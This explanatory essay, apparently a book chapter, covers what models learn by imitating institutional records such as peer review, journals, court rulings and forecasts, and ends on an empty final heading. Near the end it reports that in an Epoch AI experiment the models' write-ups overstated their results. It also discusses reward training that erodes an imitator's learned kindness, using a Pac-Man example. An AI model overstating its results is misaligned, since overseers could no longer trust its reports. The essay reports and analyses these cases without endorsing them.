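An imitation learner has no score to exploit, but the authors it imitates do, because they need reviewers' approval and learn what reviewers like. Some of their adaptations are harmless or useful, such as adding a conflict-of-interest statement, but others weaken the filter. Carneiro and colleagues mention authors who treat review as a lottery and others who arrange to review their own papers. In 2021, a paper that one of two NeurIPS committees rejected had a 15 percent chance of acceptance by the other. If each later submission had the same independent chance, 39 percent of rejected papers would be accepted within three more attempts without any improvement.

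Reviewers may also defer to famous authors. Fletcher and Fletcher report that hiding authors' names had little or no effect on the quality of reviews in most trials. That is weak evidence against deference, because a careful reviewer can still reach a biased verdict, and 42 percent of reviewers in one study identified the authors or their institutions anyway. At an economics journal, reviewers who did not see the names were more critical and less likely to recommend acceptance. In an experiment published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Only 23 percent of reviewers recommended rejection when the laureate's name appeared alone, compared with 65 percent when the colleague's name did.

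The evidence about fashion is less direct. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers also rated whether each paper was different enough to have a major impact. The two committees' ratings had a correlation of only 0.27, about half that for overall quality. A paper whose main strength is originality therefore depends more on which reviewers it gets, and this gives authors a reason to choose familiar topics and methods. Cortes and Lawrence see some value in inconsistent reviewers, because such reviewers won't all reject the same kind of paper. This also helps an AI learning from the archive, since random mistakes by reviewers leave some of every kind of work there, whereas a shared prejudice can remove one kind almost completely.

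### When majorities contradict themselves

A group can also distort its members' views without any bias or error. Suppose Ana, Boris and Carla are judges in a contract case. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
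| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly. But most believe there was a valid contract, most believe the defendant broke it, and most believe the defendant is not liable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the court votes only on the outcome, the defendant wins. If it votes on the two issues and then applies the law, the defendant loses, although no judge has changed their mind. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of positions if it allows members any consistent views, gives them equal weight and treats every point the same way.

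A learner that reproduces majority positions can have the same problem. Suppose it learns from the three judges' opinions and a user asks it the three questions in separate conversations. Near temperature 0, it answers yes, yes and no, a combination that none of the judges holds. At temperature 1, it gives each majority answer with probability 2/3, and its three answers still contradict the law 13 times in 27. A perfect imitator that writes a whole opinion at temperature 1 takes its earlier answers into account, so it reproduces Ana's, Boris's or Carla's view, each of which is consistent.

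A learner that imitates the court's rulings instead of the judges' opinions avoids the problem only within a single case. A court may decide one issue this year and a related one ten years later, each by a sound majority, and never notice that the two rulings conflict with a third. Training on more of the court's rulings would not remove the conflict, because it lies in the majority's positions, which the learner would be reproducing correctly.

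## What happens when models are trained on institutional records?

Despite the published record's flaws, a model trained on it might learn to judge better than the people who produced it, because the model can read far more of the record than any of them could. Researchers have tested this in science, medicine and forecasting. However, many of the tests score the model against the institution's own judgments. A model that judged papers better than a journal does would lose points whenever it disagreed with the journal. Such a test can show that a model has beaten individual experts, but not that it has beaten the institution.

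### Predicting results in neuroscience

BrainBench tests whether people and language models can tell what a neuroscience study found. Each of its 200 main questions shows two versions of an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. One is the original, and the other is a copy in which neuroscientists changed the result, for instance from "decreases" to "increases", but left the background and methods alone. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave these questions to 171 neuroscientists and 15 language models, and took a model's answer to be the version to which it assigned the higher probability. The models averaged 81.4 percent and the neuroscientists 63.4 percent. Counting only answers from the fifth of neuroscientists with the highest self-rated expertise on each question raised the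 human score to 66.2 percent.

Base models did better than versions of the same models tuned for conversation, so the ability seems to come from imitation and not from later training. Luo and colleagues found no sign of memorization, the obvious alternative explanation. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online beforehand, than on later ones.

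The models clearly beat individual experts, but they might not beat a panel. If eleven neuroscientists were each independently right 63.4 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 82 percent of the time. Real experts share many of their mistakes, so a real panel would probably do worse. The models also can't beat the journal on this test, because the right answer is whatever the journal printed, whether or not the finding would replicate.

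Most of these models were also trained on a great deal of text outside neuroscience. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024) tests how much a model can learn from the journals alone. It trained GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. A version with 124 million parameters scored 63 percent, level with the experts, and one with 774 million parameters beat them. The smaller version matched the experts only with a tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) built from neuroscience papers.

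In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) repeated the training with all the text reversed letter by letter. The models did just as well, although people could hardly learn neuroscience from such text. Models and experts also find different questions difficult. In the original experiment, a question's difficulty for a model had a correlation of only 0.15 with its difficulty for experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. Noise in the human scores may explain part of this gap, but a model that has learned an institution's papers well may still make mistakes that the institution's members would not expect.

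The models also don't lead in every kind of prediction. *SciPredict* (2026) set 405 tasks based on recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and human experts scored about 20 percent. The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5 percent of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable.

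### Which research idea will work?

Researchers can compare two AI methods without relying on reviewers' judgment by running both on the same benchmarks and seeing which scores higher. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. They trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant earlier papers. The system picked the higher-scoring idea in 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs. GPT-4.1 without this training was right about half the time.

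Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, on 45 of the harder pairs. The system got 29 right, the majority vote of the five researchers on each topic got 22, and the best researchers from each topic together got 27. The system's two-pair lead over the best researchers is too small to establish much, although the scoring favored the humans. Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers by their results on these same pairs, and counted the system as right only if it gave the same answer when they swapped the order of the ideas.

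A typical paper introduces a new method and reports that it beats older ones, so a model could score well by favoring whatever looks new. The system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, which is evidence that it didn't rely on this shortcut. It was right 63.6 percent of the time on unpublished projects, drawn from a set of 35 ideas that other researchers had tried. That is lower than its score on published pairs, but the sample is small. The experiment compares the system with a small group of experts, so it doesn't show whether the system would beat a conference's reviewers at the same task.

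More recent work uses larger records of results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 labeled pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards to train 8-billion-parameter models. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast the rest of an AI training run after its first fifth. A small model trained on public logs of earlier runs matched the best large model when the training curves were smooth.

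### Learning a journal's judgment

Journals also leave a record of which ideas their editors valued. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict these choices. They reduced each published article to a "research pitch" containing only its question and theory, and labeled it with one of four tiers based on the journal's standing. Training only made the correct label more probable, so this is imitation learning in the strict sense, with a field's journals as the demonstrator.

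The models learned from 4,479 management research pitches. Gong and colleagues then tested them on 120 others, alongside 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers. The majority-vote results exclude ties.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Eleven leading models without this training, on average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
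| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The best model had only 4 billion parameters. Similar models in seven other fields, where there was no human comparison, had accuracies ranging from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology. Across all eight fields, the most confident tenth of the models' predictions were right 94.6 percent of the time on average.

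The trained model therefore predicts the decisions of its field's journals better than the people who run such journals do. This doesn't mean it judges research better. A paper may reach a top journal because of its data or methods, which the pitches leave out, or because of a famous author. The model gets credit for matching the journal's decision even if that decision was wrong.

The comparison also favored the model because it had seen thousands of labeled examples, while the editors had to guess where one tier ended and the next began. The editors barely agreed on exact tiers (0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed moderately on which pitches were better (0.307 on a similar scale). Before training, GPT-4.1 was also near chance at naming the tier, yet it picked the higher-tier pitch from a pair 76.0 percent of the time, which rose to 84.3 percent after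 training. Much of the gain on the four-tier test may therefore come from learning where the boundaries lie. Testing editors on pairs as well would show how much of the model's lead remains when knowing those boundaries gives no advantage.

More editors might not have helped. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, but it had about 21 from junior researchers, whose majority vote did no better, as we would expect if people in a field make the same mistakes. Low temperature averaged out the blunders of individual chess players, and the model, which draws on thousands of editorial decisions, can likewise average out the mistakes of individual editors, but not a preference that all the journals share.

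Institutions also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the new pitches, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on recent articles. The version trained on older articles put about 50 percent too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards.

### Citations and personal taste

Citations record the choices of a whole research community after publication. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, to predict which paper had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7 percent of the time, up from 69.7 percent before training. GPT-5.4, a much more general model, was right 81.6 percent of the time. Tong and Li's best model also picked the submission with the higher review score in 88.5 percent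 of pairs from a machine learning conference, although it had never trained on review scores.

A model could often predict which of two papers is cited more by recognizing prestigious authors or popular topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on pairs that Tong and colleagues had matched by author and institution or by topic. They compared the model only with other AI models, so the results don't show whether it beats individual researchers. It can't beat the research community as a whole on this test, because the community's citations determine the correct answers.

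Tong and colleagues also departed from imitation by using reinforcement learning to train a judge, which they rewarded for correct predictions. They then used the judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. A panel of three AI models chose the second model's ideas over the same model's ideas from before this training in 81.5 percent of cases. Nobody carried the ideas out, so we don't know whether they were better research or only closer to what AI judges rate highly.

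A model of a community's taste can miss what individual members want. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum computing researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals. A general model of the field's preferences scored 0.680 at predicting their choices, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to confident choices. Adapting it to each researcher, using 15 of that person's earlier choices, raised the score to 0.693, a difference of about one answer across all 70 test questions. The general model may represent the community poorly because it learned from AI judges' verdicts. But two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so no single model of the field could predict both researchers' choices on those pairs.

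### Diagnoses settled by a panel

Medical images let researchers compare individual and collective judgments of the same material. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina, and they often disagree. In 2018, Krause and co-authors at Google had three retinal specialists grade images separately and then discuss their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They then measured how well individual doctors and an algorithm agreed with this consensus, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. General ophthalmologists scored 0.80 to 0.84, and the algorithm scored 0.84. The specialists' own grades from before the discussion scored 0.82 to 0.91. The algorithm matched the best ophthalmologist but not the best specialist, though the specialists had an advantage because each had helped to form the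 consensus.

The algorithm caught 97.1 percent of moderate or worse cases, while a majority vote of ophthalmologists caught 83.8 percent. It also wrongly flagged 7.7 percent of the other images, compared with 1.9 percent for the majority vote. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to send a healthy person for another examination.

Most of the algorithm's training labels still came from individual graders, but Krause and co-authors tuned it with a small set of consensus labels and gave it sharper images. Its score for ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.934 to 0.986. This gain reflects both changes together, so it doesn't show how much the consensus labels contributed.

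### Forecasts and market prices

Events settle most forecasting questions, so a model can in principle beat both the experts and the institution. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081. The report projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

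AI systems may have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. Cassi's system gathers current information and combines forecasts from several models, so its success doesn't show what imitation alone can do.

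Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

Live tournaments avoid the problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, and four of them finished ahead of every individual system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus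 contest, an AI system was in first place in August and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems. The best systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters, but not clearly better.

The tournament also shows that combining forecasts indiscriminately hurts performance. A team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points per question and did much worse than the team of the ten best.

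Beating the institution is harder. About half of ForecastBench's question types come from prediction platforms, where many people's forecasts or bets produce a single probability. The test gives entrants that probability, so an entrant that copied it would do as well as the crowd. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants' scores with the score from copying in August 2026. Among entrants with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than copying. After correcting for the number of entrants, none reliably did better, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. A system can therefore match elite forecasters on these questions mainly by starting from the crowd's answer.

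### Training on curated text

Developers also train general-purpose models on institutional text. The question is what this text adds when model size and computing power stay the same. Interest grew in 2023, when *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., Microsoft) reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters could solve about half of a standard set of programming problems. But GPT-3.5, a larger model, had written the textbooks, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of textbook-style writing from that of learning from a stronger model.

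In 2024, Penedo and co-authors trained models of equal size on equal amounts of either ordinary web text or web text that a classifier had rated as educational. The educational text raised scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 33 to 37 percent, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. A stricter filter raised scores on such exams further but made the models worse at commonsense questions. The classifier did not check whether anyone had edited or reviewed the pages. An earlier study led by Penedo found that well-filtered web text alone could produce better models than the Pile, a collection that mixes web pages with books, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

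A model trained on a narrow selection of text will miss some skills, but it may be able to learn them later with little additional data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without any feedback on how to respond to check. At its last checkpoint, one of these models put 48 percent of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a normally trained model. Yet among legal replies, its top choice matched the move actually played 64 percent of the time, nearly as often as the normal model's 68 percent. When they restored the missing feedback late in training, models learned the skill with less than 1 percent of the data a new model would need, or up to 7.5 percent counting the steps needed to restart training.

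A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on text with very little of the programming language Rust later regained most of its Rust ability in a similar way. This suggests that a developer could train mainly on institutional text and easily add informal writing later. But Marosi and Antal withheld only particular skills, subjects and languages, and a model trained on almost no informal writing might have more to learn.

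### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates what the institution contributes. Researchers could test this directly by training two identical models on different versions of the same material, one written by individuals and the other by the institution, and scoring both against an answer key that neither group wrote. They could use preprints and their published versions, for example, or judges' separate opinions and the court's rulings. No study seems to have done this. The GPT-2 experiments have a similar design because they include a model trained on general web text, but that text differs from neuroscience papers in subject as well as in how people produced it.

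The closest evidence comes from the survey by Uma and co-authors, which found that models usually learned more from individual labels than from majority labels. However, a majority vote is a crude institution because it discards disagreement without the discussion that let the retinal specialists correct one another.

The direct test may be missing because individual judgments are harder to collect than institutional records. Journals have already sorted thousands of articles into tiers, and anyone can collect the results. Gong and colleagues obtained 384 ratings from editors. Training a second model on individual judgments of the same 4,479 management pitches would have required more than 14,000, at the expert panel's rate of about three ratings per pitch.

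## What can an imitator not learn from finished work?

Institutional records show what people concluded but little of how they got there. Courts publish their rulings but deliberate in private, and most authors delete their failed drafts. If institutions improve mainly through the work they don't publish, a model trained on their output may not get far beyond what those institutions already know.

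### What the record leaves out

Suppose a chemist tries ten ways of making a compound, nine fail, and the paper describes only the tenth. A model trained on many such papers can learn what a successful method looks like. It learns much less about what to do when a method fails, because it has rarely seen anyone notice a failure, find the cause and change the method. The program that copied a driver's steering had the same problem at the edge of the road, because it had rarely seen a driver steer back from there.

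Papers also leave out skills that people can't easily put into words. A technician may recognize a contaminated sample by its look, and a student learns to do this by working at the same bench. Papers leave out private arguments too. If a referee's objection persuades an author to cut a paragraph, readers of the published paper see neither the paragraph nor the objection.

Some institutions keep more of their drafts and discussions than others. Wikipedia stores its articles' revisions and its editors' arguments about them, and many software projects keep reviewers' comments on code changes. The Polymath mathematicians worked in blog comments, so their abandoned ideas are recorded alongside the ones that led to a proof. A model trained on this material can imitate both the corrected work and how people corrected it. But these archives contain only what people typed, and Cohen's plan to record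 a household's keystrokes has the same limit.

### Reconstructing the missing reasoning

Readers can often work out the steps an author skipped. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to get a model to do this for its own training data. They split mathematical web pages into short passages and asked GPT-4o-mini to write the background knowledge and reasoning behind each one. One page, about a method for summarizing data with fewer numbers, includes a step that shifts the data so that its average is zero, but barely explains why. GPT-4o-mini added that the method finds the directions in which the data varies most, and that an average far from zero would distort the result.

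Ruan and colleagues then trained a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, to predict both the passages and the added thoughts. They compared it with models trained on different text using the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on two tests, MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
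| Original pages, repeated many times | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| New pages in place of the repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases of the original pages | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Original pages with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The reconstructed thoughts helped more than new pages, although the model with new pages was trained on about 17 times as much original text. Pairing each thought with the passage it explained also mattered. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages, the scores fell to 22.4 and 20.2.

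GPT-4o-mini was a much stronger model than the one it was helping, so some of the gain probably came from its own knowledge of mathematics. A second experiment reduced its role. GPT-4o-mini wrote thoughts for a small starter set, and the small model then wrote its own thoughts for a larger set of pages, trained on them and repeated the process. For each passage it wrote four candidate thoughts and picked one at random, with the odds in proportion to this weight:

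weight = (probability of the thought followed by the passage) / (probability of writing that thought after seeing the passage)

The weight is higher for a simple thought that makes the passage easier to predict, and lower for one the model is likely to write when given the passage. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and stayed above those of models that used the same computing power to train repeatedly on the original pages. GSM8K scores fell from round to round in the standard test, but further training on similar problems removed the decline.

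This is a real gain from imitation, since nothing in the process checks answers or rewards correct ones. For the same reason, the method can't correct errors in the published record. The best thought for a passage is the one that makes the printed words most predictable, so if the passage contains an error, the best thought leads to that error. If papers exaggerate the size of an effect, the reconstructed reasoning will support the exaggeration. The method also restores only the steps that lead to a published claim. The chemist's nine failed attempts leave almost no trace in the paper, so a model that filled them in would be guessing.

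### Can a fixed model imitate learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that imitation would miss something even if institutions recorded everything, including failures. People and institutions improve by changing what they know over months and years. Companies usually freeze a language model's weights before they release it, and Byrnes thinks a frozen model can't copy that kind of change.

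Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. A fifteen-year-old can't become a leading expert by taking better notes, because twenty years of work change how a person thinks. Byrnes expects a model to be good at imitating a person as they are today, and also after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that is new to them, if that branch is in its training data. He doesn't expect it to imitate the month of learning in a way that would work for a subject nobody has written about.

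In an earlier exchange with Cole Wyeth, another safety researcher, Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by playing against itself. Suppose its developers train it at chess until it reaches a rating of 2500, about the level of a human grandmaster, and save every stage of its progress. They then train a language model on these records, freeze its weights, and ask it to continue the trend to 3500 without playing any practice games. On the standard rating formula, a player rated 2500 scores about one point in 300 games against a player rated 3500. Byrnes is confident that the frozen model would fail. AlphaZero reaches 3500 by playing millions more games and adjusting its network as it plays.

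Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed. It could consider every possible program, find the one that produced the records, and keep running it. A real language model can only run programs that fit a network of its size and design. Byrnes thinks it very unlikely that any of these contains a second, working learning algorithm that improves over millions of steps. His claim is therefore about practical systems, and one respondent thought he should have made it about the design of today's networks instead of imitation.

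The argument applies to institutions too. A model trained on the mathematics of 1800 might write like a mathematician of 1800 indefinitely, while the profession moved on. Gong and colleagues found a mild version of this when a model they had trained on older articles misjudged newer ones. Companies deal with this by training new models on newer records. One of Byrnes's readers suggested treating the whole series of models as a single learner, which improves with experience. But if each new model only imitates, the series can only follow the institution.

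### Could notes carry the learning?

Many people who disagree with Byrnes think a frozen model can learn by writing things down. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones and rely on diaries and whiteboards. Developers give models similar aids, including saved summaries of past conversations and instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session.

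Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however many notes it wrote for itself. In a textbook on a new subject, most sentences connect one unfamiliar idea to another. A student makes sense of them slowly, and what she learned last week changes how she reads today. A frozen model's weights don't change as it reads, so it reads its own notes with no more understanding of the subject than it had when it read the textbook.

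The technical version of this argument starts with how a language model produces each word. It passes information through perhaps a hundred layers in order, with later layers building on earlier ones. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If none of these ideas is in the weights, the model has to rebuild the whole chain in a single pass, then start again at the first layer for the next word. The last layers' results can reach the first layers only through the chosen word, and a choice among 100,000 possible words carries at most about 17 bits of information.

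One respondent replied that text can convey a great deal if there is enough of it. A model might write an explanation so well suited to its own early layers that it could recover the idea almost immediately when reading it back. It could try several explanations and keep the ones that worked. The respondent conceded that current models are bad at this and might need reinforcement learning to improve. But automating AI research might not require this skill, because the field's basic concepts already exist and much of the remaining work consists of combining them.

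Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. He points out that companies spend billions of dollars on training data. This spending fits his view that models understand only what is in their weights, but it also fits the simpler view that more data improves models in many ways.

A language experiment described in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* comes closer to a test. Google researchers had models learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from text supplied during use. A standard model lost much of its ability in the first language once it started on the second. A model with components that kept updating their weights, some quickly and some slowly, retained nearly all of it. This supports Byrnes on the value of changing weights. But the standard model did learn something from the prompt alone, and learning a new language, which mostly means learning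 new words for familiar things, is easier than learning a new branch of mathematics.

The components in these designs learn by associating and predicting what they read, without a reward for results, so continued learning doesn't require reinforcement learning. However, the models were small, and the approach is expensive to offer widely because each user's copy would gradually diverge.

### Imitating the learner

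Gwern Branwen objected that Byrnes overestimates the difficulty of putting AlphaZero-style search inside a language model. A Go board has 361 points, so a model can write out a position, with an estimate of each move's value, in under a thousand tokens. A model that reads 200,000 tokens at once can fit about 200 positions, enough to consider the 14 most promising moves and 14 replies to each. It can use the results to correct its estimates for the original position, train on the corrected estimates and move on to the next position.

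Byrnes didn't dispute that this might work. But the scheme changes the model's weights, as he had said any such method must. It also trains the model on its own improved estimates and no longer on human behavior.

Wyeth replies that a good enough imitation of a person would also learn, because learning is one of the things people do. Wyeth imagines an outer process that trains the system only to match a human demonstrator. Through this training, the system acquires an inner process, a rule for updating itself, which keeps working after the training ends. Wyeth agrees that today's language models would fail the AlphaZero test, but thinks a future imitator could pass it if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games.

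The two disagree about whether anyone could find such a rule by imitation. Byrnes notes that even ambitious automatic searches for learning algorithms choose among options that can be specified in about 100 bits, roughly the information in a dozen characters of code. Real learning algorithms take far more to write down. On the other side, one of Byrnes's readers trained a small network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network was trained only on runs of 50 steps but kept learning up to step 100. That strategy requires only a count of how often each machine has paid out, so imitating it is much simpler than imitating someone who founds a new field.

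Much of the exchange concerned safety, because Wyeth's plan for safe AI relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument. That argument doesn't cover an imitator that goes on to learn from rewards. Byrnes gave the example of a Pac-Man player that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts and then trains to maximize its score. That training would soon make it stop being kind. Wyeth's plan avoids this because the AI's only objective is to match the demonstrator, but the plan depends on an imitator that nobody has built.

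Wyeth also conceded that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for a thousand years, since nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right behavior would be. Institutions can last much longer than people. The Royal Society has published a scientific journal since 1665, and English courts have cited earlier rulings for even longer. Their records show learning on a scale that no individual's notes could. But there are few such institutions, and each has had only one history, so an imitator that had to discover how institutions learn would have very few examples.

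### Learning from results

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, think AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but argue that it probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important fields, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data. A system trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. People got past such explanations by testing them against the world.

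They make a similar objection to training on human ratings. If an expert judges cake recipes only by reading them, the system can't discover a good recipe that the expert doesn't appreciate, but it can if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. Peer review is mostly like reading the recipe, since reviewers assess a study without repeating it, while replication is like baking the cake. By this reasoning, a model rewarded for pleasing referees would inherit their blind spots, while one rewarded for results that replicate could go beyond them.

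Go provides the clearest comparison of the two approaches. AlphaGo, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, began with a network that learned to imitate strong players from about 30 million positions in their games. It predicted their next move correctly 57 percent of the time. DeepMind then used self-play, with a reward for winning, to train a network that beat the imitator in more than 80 percent of their games. AlphaGo went on to beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one, using a search through possible continuations and another network that estimated who was ahead. Within that search, the imitator's suggestions worked better than the stronger network's. DeepMind's researchers thought this was because people consider a wider variety of promising moves.

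AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, was given the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at playing, and the self-taught network was beating it within a day of training.

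Search was as important as training. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 on DeepMind's scale, but its network was rated only 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739 with search, so it would probably have beaten the self-taught network playing without search.

Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems that learned through such simulated play did not progress from closed problems like Go to messier real ones. They expect this to change as AI systems act in the world and measure quantities such as exam results or the strength of a material. A court has no equivalent measure of whether it decided a case correctly.

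Mathematics falls in between, because computers can check a proof but people have to decide what is worth proving. AlphaProof, the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. Its results don't show how well it would have done without the human proofs.

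### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

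AI systems can therefore help prove things that the whole mathematical profession had failed to prove for 167 years, which is a stronger result than beating individual mathematicians. But the proof is weak evidence about imitation, because Claude, like other leading models, doesn't learn by imitation alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) also reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

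Imitation presumably gave Claude its knowledge of existing mathematics, and a checker can separate valid attempts from invalid ones without human judgment. We don't know how much each of these contributed, or how much came from reinforcement learning. Giving Claude's base model the same problem, guidance and checker would help distinguish these contributions.

The proof also bears on the dispute about notes. It is seventeen million lines long, far more than Claude could have read at once. A library of checked results suits a reader with no lasting memory, because anyone can use a proved statement without rereading its proof. If Claude's weights stayed fixed throughout, it got very far using notes of this kind. Byrnes could answer that Claude relied on Lean where human mathematicians rely on understanding. He had already pointed out, about an earlier AI system for mathematics, that people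 made progress for centuries without proof assistants.

It is also unclear whether the proof contains the new concepts that Byrnes thinks frozen models can't build. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians won't know whether the proof contains a powerful new idea or an enormous number of familiar steps until they understand it.

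### Can AI invent a training method?

The results are less favorable in AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

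We would expect this if a model learns from published papers what successful research looks like but not how to succeed. But both models had also gone through reinforcement learning, which evidently hadn't supplied the missing skill either. The experiment involved a single human method, and its results are reported as early. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, and notes that AI agents make progress on research tasks when success is easy to check. That may explain much of the difference from mathematics. Researchers can also check a training method fairly easily, by running it and measuring the result, but each check takes far more time and computing power than checking a step of a proof, so a model can make far fewer attempts.

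The result may not hold for long. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the abilities needed for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Epoch also tested two newer models that already knew of the human technique. They did better than the other two, which didn't know of it, though this may be partly because they are better models in general. They still didn't fully solve the task, so knowing the technique was not enough to reproduce everything the researchers had achieved with it.

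## Can an institution be built from copies of a model?

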